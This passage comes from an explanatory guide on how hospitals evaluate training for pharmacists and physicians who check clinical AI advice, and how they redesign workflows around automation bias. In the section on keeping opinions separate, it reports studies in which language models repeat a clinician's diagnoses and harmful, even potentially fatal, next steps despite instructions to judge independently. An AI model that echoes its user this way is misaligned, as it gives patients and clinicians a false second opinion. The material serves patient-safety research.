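A hospital should therefore also report how often the final answer was wrong when the AI's advice was wrong, whatever the person thought at first. For the pharmacist with 60 orders, this happened in 10 of 16 cases (63%). Learning to resist the AI would not have helped with the six mistakes the pharmacist shared with it. Preventing those would require the pharmacist to know more about the drugs or a second person to check the order.

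### Designing the evaluation

Suppose a hospital wants to test a course with 40 pharmacists. It randomly chooses 20 to take the course now and asks the other 20 to wait. Both groups do a drill a week after the course and another four months later, and then the waiting group takes the course. The drills use two sets of new cases. Half of each group starts with one set and half with the other, so a difference in difficulty does not look like learning or forgetting. The order of cases also varies from person to person, since the AI's latest mistake can affect a pharmacist's trust in its next answer. Whoever scores the answers should not know who has taken the course.

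| Part of the evaluation | What the hospital can learn | What it still will not know |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen comparison group | Whether the course made a difference | Which part of the course helped |
| New cases | Whether people can use what they learned on an unfamiliar patient | Whether they will still do so months later |
| Repeat test after four months | Whether the benefit lasts | Whether people check as well when nobody is testing them |
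| Separate scores for omission and commission errors | Which kind of failure needs more practice | Why people made the error |
| Time taken for each case | How much extra work the checking creates | Whether people used the time well |
| Audit of real orders | How many errors get past staff | Whether the course caused any change, unless there is a comparison group |

Suppose each pharmacist faces ten planted errors in the first drill. The untrained group misses 40% of them and the trained group misses 25%. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24. The interval would be somewhat wider after accounting for the similarity among decisions made by the same pharmacist. The course probably helped, but the benefit could be small.

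The ten errors should include both wrong advice and missing warnings, with a separate score for each. A course may help with only one of them, as practice with missed alarms did in Berlin, and a single score could hide that.

The hospital should report time separately from accuracy. Peh and colleagues record time but do not score it, because someone who accepts the AI's output without reading it will always be fastest. The hospital still needs to plan for any extra time. If trained pharmacists take 20 seconds longer per order, a pharmacy with 1,000 orders a day needs more than five extra hours of work each day.

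For the audit, a pharmacist rechecks a random sample of real orders without seeing the AI's advice. This is the closest measure of what happens to patients, but it needs a very large sample. If the AI is wrong on 1% of orders and staff miss 40% of those errors, only 4 orders in 1,000 go out with an AI error. To have a good chance of detecting a fall to 2 in 1,000, the hospital would have to recheck about 12,000 orders from each group. A smaller audit can still reveal a serious problem, such as repeated errors with one drug.

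Incident reports and overrides are easier to count but harder to interpret. Reports may increase after a good course because staff recognise more AI errors. Staff may also override the AI more often, either because they are catching more errors or rejecting more good advice, so someone has to check a sample of overrides to see whether they were correct.

### Common ways that evaluations mislead

- Participants do the same cases before and after the course, so some of them simply remember the answers.
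- The hospital trains only those who failed a first test. With the pass mark of 8 out of 10, two-thirds of the pharmacists who failed despite a long-run rate of 80% would pass a second attempt without any training.
- The supplier updates the software between the two tests, and the hospital credits the course with the improvement.
- Participants use another AI to find the planted errors. When Peh and colleagues gave a current model drafts with errors and the source material, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. Unless staff have such a tool at work, the drill should block it.
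- The results leave out people who missed the second test, who may have been the busiest or least interested.
- The hospital calculates a dozen scores and reports the one that improved. It should choose the main score before the course begins.
- A small trial finds no significant difference, and managers conclude that the course does not work. With 20 people in each group, a useful benefit could easily go undetected.

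## Changing the workflow where training is not enough

Even well-trained staff miss some AI errors. If those errors could do serious harm, a hospital has to change how staff work with the tool. The hospital can ask staff to decide before they see the AI's advice, show them how much to trust each answer, require an extra check, or let the AI act alone only on low-risk tasks. Each change has drawbacks and can fail.

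### Whether clinicians can be the main safeguard

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that human vigilance is too unreliable to make AI safe. They recommend designing the work to support clinicians' attention.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, *BMJ*, May 2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid lump harmless after an ultrasound examination, but the AI flags it as probably cancer. If the specialist accepts the AI's result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and the specialist may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output. Toro-Tobon objects that clinicians short of time cannot both care for patients and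 reliably correct software whose reasoning they cannot see.

Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls much human oversight of AI symbolic, because time pressure and automation bias reduce it to quick approvals. Constant human review may be impossible in countries with very many patients per clinician.

One reply is that people do catch many errors. Physicians in the Imperial simulation stopped 83% of unsafe doses. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. When the AI gave a wrong answer with a fluent explanation, the public's accuracy fell by about 21%. Accuracy held steady among the physicians, who could compare the explanation with what they already knew.

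Another reply is that some decisions need a responsible person. Medical Protection (2025), which defends doctors and dentists in legal cases, describes the usual reason for human sign-off, that clinicians contribute professional judgement. The thyroid specialist can ask whether the patient would accept a small risk of cancer to avoid a biopsy, and answer for the decision later.

These replies justify keeping clinicians involved, but they do not show that clinicians can be the only safeguard. Even in the Imperial simulation, about one unsafe dose in six got through. According to a commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Even a well-trained pharmacist lacks the necessary knowledge of the system if they do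 not know that a filter has hidden a warning.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In the enoxaparin case, a pharmacist who decides before seeing the AI's advice would enter 50 mg once a day. When the screen then showed the AI's 50 mg twice a day, the difference would be obvious. A pharmacist who saw the AI's dose first might never calculate their own.

The Columbia experiment supports this order. People who saw the AI's suggestion first deferred to it more. Even physicians did, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation.

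A trial in which the AI's advice was mostly correct gave a different result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 could use the AI from the start. The other 43 answered alone, pasted their answers into the AI with the case, and then revised them.

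| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| AI's answer included all three of the physician's first diagnoses | 3% of sampled cases | 48% of sampled cases |

Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice scored 75% on their own. Overall scores were 3 points higher when physicians saw the advice first than when they answered alone first (95% interval, 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher). For the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect a patient, scores were 8.9 points higher when they saw it first (1.1 to 16).

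The trial does not show which order helps physicians catch errors. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who followed it closely would usually have done well. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the group that saw the AI second, so some of that group's improvement may come from a second chance to think.

Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded their answers before seeing the AI's answers were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers first were only slightly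 more accurate, because they also accepted more of its mistakes. For life-threatening findings, the order made little difference.

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found the opposite pattern of agreement in 82 difficult hormone cases. Five junior specialists who decided first ended up closer to the AI's answers than three who had its advice from the start. The two groups had similar accuracy, at 48% to 56% for those who decided first and 45% to 60% for the others. With so few doctors, individual habits could explain the difference in agreement. Still, the result suggests that writing down an answer first does not guarantee that a doctor will stick to it.

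No single order of advice is therefore best, and the experiments with pharmacists have not settled which order suits pill checking. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice makes most sense when a wrong answer could do serious harm and the clinician can work out an answer independently. It makes less sense when the AI is used mainly to suggest rare diagnoses that the clinician would not think of.

It may also take more time. The 57-second difference in the trial by Everett and colleagues could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds after they excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time. A hospital should do its own timing of the procedure, since an extra minute on each of 1,000 orders a day would add up to nearly 17 hours.

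### Keeping the two opinions separate

An AI that receives the clinician's answer may repeat it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, this happened despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A doctor could then mistake the repeated answer for a second opinion. AHRQ notes that people may examine AI output less carefully when it supports what they already suspect.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a simulated clinician's list of diagnoses affected 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it than without the clinician's input. The largest drop was 29.8 points, for GPT-4o, while several versions showed no clear decline.

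The simulated clinicians also suggested harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Newer models may do better, but the difference between models is a reason to test the hospital's own model before relying on it for a second opinion.

The simplest remedy is for clinicians to record their answers where the AI cannot read them. The software can then compare those answers with the AI's. If clinicians have to type into the same chat, they should at least say they are unsure. Lopez and colleagues found that prompts expressing the clinician's uncertainty recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input in the three models they tested.

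Clinicians can also see the AI's result before they have formed their own judgment. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see the AI's "normal" label in their patient list before opening the images. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. A hospital that wants independent first readings has to remove such labels from worklists, emails and previews as well as from the main screen.

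Patients may also prefer that physicians judge a case before looking at the AI's output. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's distrust of diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician worked in this order.

### Showing how far to trust each answer

A display that marks doubtful answers could direct staff's attention to the cases that most need it. Qazi and colleagues posted the main trial of this idea, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in June 2026. Their earlier study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found that trained doctors scored lower when some of the AI advice was faulty.

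In the new trial, 72 physicians with at least 10 hours of AI training worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

- **A general accuracy figure**, which showed how well ChatGPT had done on standard medical tests.
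- **A rating for each recommendation**, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average from three LLMs of different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could be too small to matter much or nearly twice this estimate.

The trial cannot show which cue helped, because everyone in the treatment group saw both. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since only it distinguished good recommendations from bad ones. A high general accuracy figure might lead people to trust the wrong answers more. To separate the effects, researchers would need four groups: no cue, the traffic light alone, the accuracy figure alone, and both. The score also appears to cover all six cases, so part of the gain could have come from doctors accepting more good advice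 when the light was green.

The published results also do not show what happens when the light is green but should not be. The closest evidence comes from the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, in which physicians were much more likely to give up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. A false green light could have a similar effect, and it would be harder to check than a citation because it contains no passage to read.

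Whether the light helps overall depends on how many errors it marks red. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers and doctors miss 50 of them without a light. With one, they miss 20% of the errors marked red and 80% of those marked green:

| Errors marked red | Red errors missed | Green errors missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 40 | 8 | 48 | 56 |

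In this invented example, a light that marks fewer than half of the errors red makes care less safe than no light. Before buying a display, the hospital can run known errors through it and check what share it marks red. The hospital should also count the correct answers that the display marks red, because doctors may reject them.

Three models can make the same mistake, particularly if they all receive the same incomplete record. If nobody enters the woman's creatinine in the enoxaparin case, every model may rate the standard dose as correct. Averaging the ratings can also hide a useful disagreement. If two models rate an answer at 90 and 85 and the third rates it at 20, the average is 65, although the third may be the only one that accounted for her kidney function. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, warn that pressure towards consensus among models can suppress a correct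 minority answer. A display could show the lowest rating or mark the disagreement. The hospital also needs approval to send patient data to each extra model.

Another option is to hide the advice when the AI is unsure. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard favours a version of this, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. In a study of 227 radiologists, his team found that AI help did not improve accuracy on average and that uncertain advice made it worse. He proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure themselves. But *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding uncertain advice also increases missed problems (false negatives). Staff may take an empty screen as reassurance, so the screen should show that the AI has not assessed the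 case.

### Requiring a check before acting

Software can make people pause at a risky moment. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested different messages about responsibility on 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's answer and could then change their own.

| Message about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
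|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI side share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder appears when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Reminding physicians when they disagreed with the AI worked much better than telling them in advance that they were responsible. But the experiment did not specifically test whether physicians resisted wrong advice. Those who received the reminders changed their answers more often than the control group, so much of the gain may have come from accepting correct advice. Each group had only 24 physicians. Liu and Wu acknowledge that people might start to ignore the reminders, as they do other frequent alerts. The reminders also do not help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because they appear only after a disagreement.

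Fogliato and colleagues cite other experiments in which people had to request the AI's advice or wait for it to load. These delays reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance, but the work took longer.

A second person who works independently can catch some of the AI errors that the first person misses. Suppose the first pharmacist misses 40 of 100 AI errors. If a second pharmacist works out the dose alone and misses 40% of those, 16 get through. If the second pharmacist sees that a colleague and the AI have already approved the order, they might miss 80%, and 32 would get through. In the aviation study by Skitka and colleagues, crews of two made as many automation-related errors as people working alone. At three minutes each, second checks on 40 high-risk orders a day would take two hours of pharmacist time, so a hospital can do them only for selected drugs.

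For the most dangerous actions, the software can block the order until it has the necessary evidence. It could hold a treatment dose of enoxaparin until a recent weight and creatinine are available, then calculate the patient's creatinine clearance by a fixed rule and compare the dose with the label. This would stop the wrong dose in the workshop example even if nobody suspected an error. The rule needs careful testing, because it would not catch the error if it also mixed up pounds and kilograms.

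No published trial seems to have tested such blocks against AI errors. Their main drawback is that they delay treatment. A patient with a dangerous clot may need a first dose before any blood results are available, so a senior clinician needs a way to release it and record why. Staff in a hurry may also type in a guess to get past the screen, so the software should take the result and its date directly from the laboratory system. Hospitals should use blocks sparingly, because staff who meet one on every order will look for ways around them.

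### Loosening supervision in stages

Human checks can also be reduced gradually, starting with a low-risk task. Suppose an AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Supervision could loosen in three stages:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
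3. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

Acne creams are a sensible place to start, because most mistakes would do limited harm and patients can stop using the cream. The same stages would be much riskier for a blood thinner. If a physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without an error, it could be as high as 0.6%. These limits hold only if the physician notices every error. If they notice only half, the limits double. A reviewer who decides on a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would provide stronger evidence.

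A weekly sample can also miss a new problem. If the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, 2 of them wrong, and a physician checks 20, the sample would include a wrong one in about one week in five. A hospital that uses this approach should therefore sample risky cases more heavily and return to full review after a software update or a serious error. Each stage should end only when the results are good enough, however many patients the AI has treated.

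The argument for eventually removing the human is that supervision can make a good system worse. Medical Economics, citing a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, reports that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone at a task, adding a physician tends to worsen the results. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) makes a similar point about complex medical reasoning, but notes that such tests do not reflect the full range of clinical practice. A doctor treating a patient may have information that the AI was not given.

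The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a compromise proposed by the scholar Price. For now, hospitals and regulators should give clinicians clear, limited oversight duties, supported by training and monitoring. In the long term, regulators should evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant supervision. This would set a higher standard for the software, because its maker could no longer rely on clinicians to correct it.

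### Who is answerable for a missed error

Clinicians who approve an AI's advice are usually professionally responsible for the decision, and Liu and Wu write that current arrangements often place most of the legal burden on them too. Their experiment gives little reason to think this makes patients safer, since physicians told they were fully responsible were no more accurate. Kupfer and colleagues also found that reminding people of their responsibility did not make them check more.

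*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* warns against confusing formal responsibility with effective oversight, because clinicians may have to answer for omissions they could not easily see. Abulibdeh proposes moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use AI. A report from a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA* calls for developers, clinicians, regulators and patients to share responsibility (described in Stanford Medicine, 2025). The law differs between countries, so a hospital needs legal advice on who would pay compensation.

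For its own investigations, a hospital can divide responsibility according to what each party could have done:

- **The clinician** answers for doing the assigned check with reasonable care, given the time and information available.
- **The hospital** answers for choosing the tool, assigning a check that people can actually do, and acting on known faults.
- **The developer** answers for defects in the software and for telling customers about its limits and changes.

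In the tabletop case, a pharmacist approved 150 mg of enoxaparin for a woman who weighed 70 kg. If the screen showed both "154 lb" and "154 kg", the pharmacist should have questioned the discrepancy. If it showed only "154 kg" and the pharmacist never saw the patient, most of the responsibility lies with the supplier that changed the conversion and the hospital that did not test the update. Either way, the hospital owes the patient an explanation.

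When clinicians supervise an AI less closely, they do not see most of its decisions, so no individual checker can be responsible for them. The organisation running the AI has to accept that responsibility in writing before the AI issues its first unreviewed prescription.

### Choosing between training, a new workflow and withdrawal

Whether to rely on training or change the workflow depends on how much harm an error could do, whether staff can notice it, and whether they have time to look. Drills can test the last two if staff do similar cases both without time pressure and at normal working speed.

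| What the hospital finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Staff miss the error at first but catch it after practice, and have time to check at work | Train them and repeat the drill |
| Staff catch it in a quiet drill but miss it at working speed | Reduce the number of checks, add staff or automate part of the check |
| Staff still miss it after practice, even with plenty of time | Give them the missing information, bring in an independent checker or block the action |
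| One missed error could kill or permanently injure someone | Add a block or an independent second check, even if staff do well in drills |
| The risk of such harm is still too high after these changes | Withdraw the tool or switch off that function |

With the invented chemotherapy tool, an error gets through about every 12 days. If training cut the staff's miss rate from 40% to 20%, one would get through every 25 days, which is still far too often for an error that can kill. Adding a second pharmacist who independently missed 20% of the remaining errors would extend the interval to 125 days. Adding a block on doses above the protocol's limit that stopped 90% of the rest would extend it to about three and a half years.

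The hospital's medication-safety committee should decide what risk is acceptable before it sees these results, and keep monitoring the tool afterwards. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* proposes a review when alerts keep increasing without a matching increase in clinical action. The review can lead to adjusting the tool, redesigning the workflow or withdrawing the tool.

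Before withdrawing a tool, the hospital should compare it with the care that would replace it. Switching off the chemotherapy tool could increase the harm if pharmacists working without it would let through a dangerous dose every six months. If they would let one through every ten years, the hospital should withdraw the tool until its supplier can make it safer.
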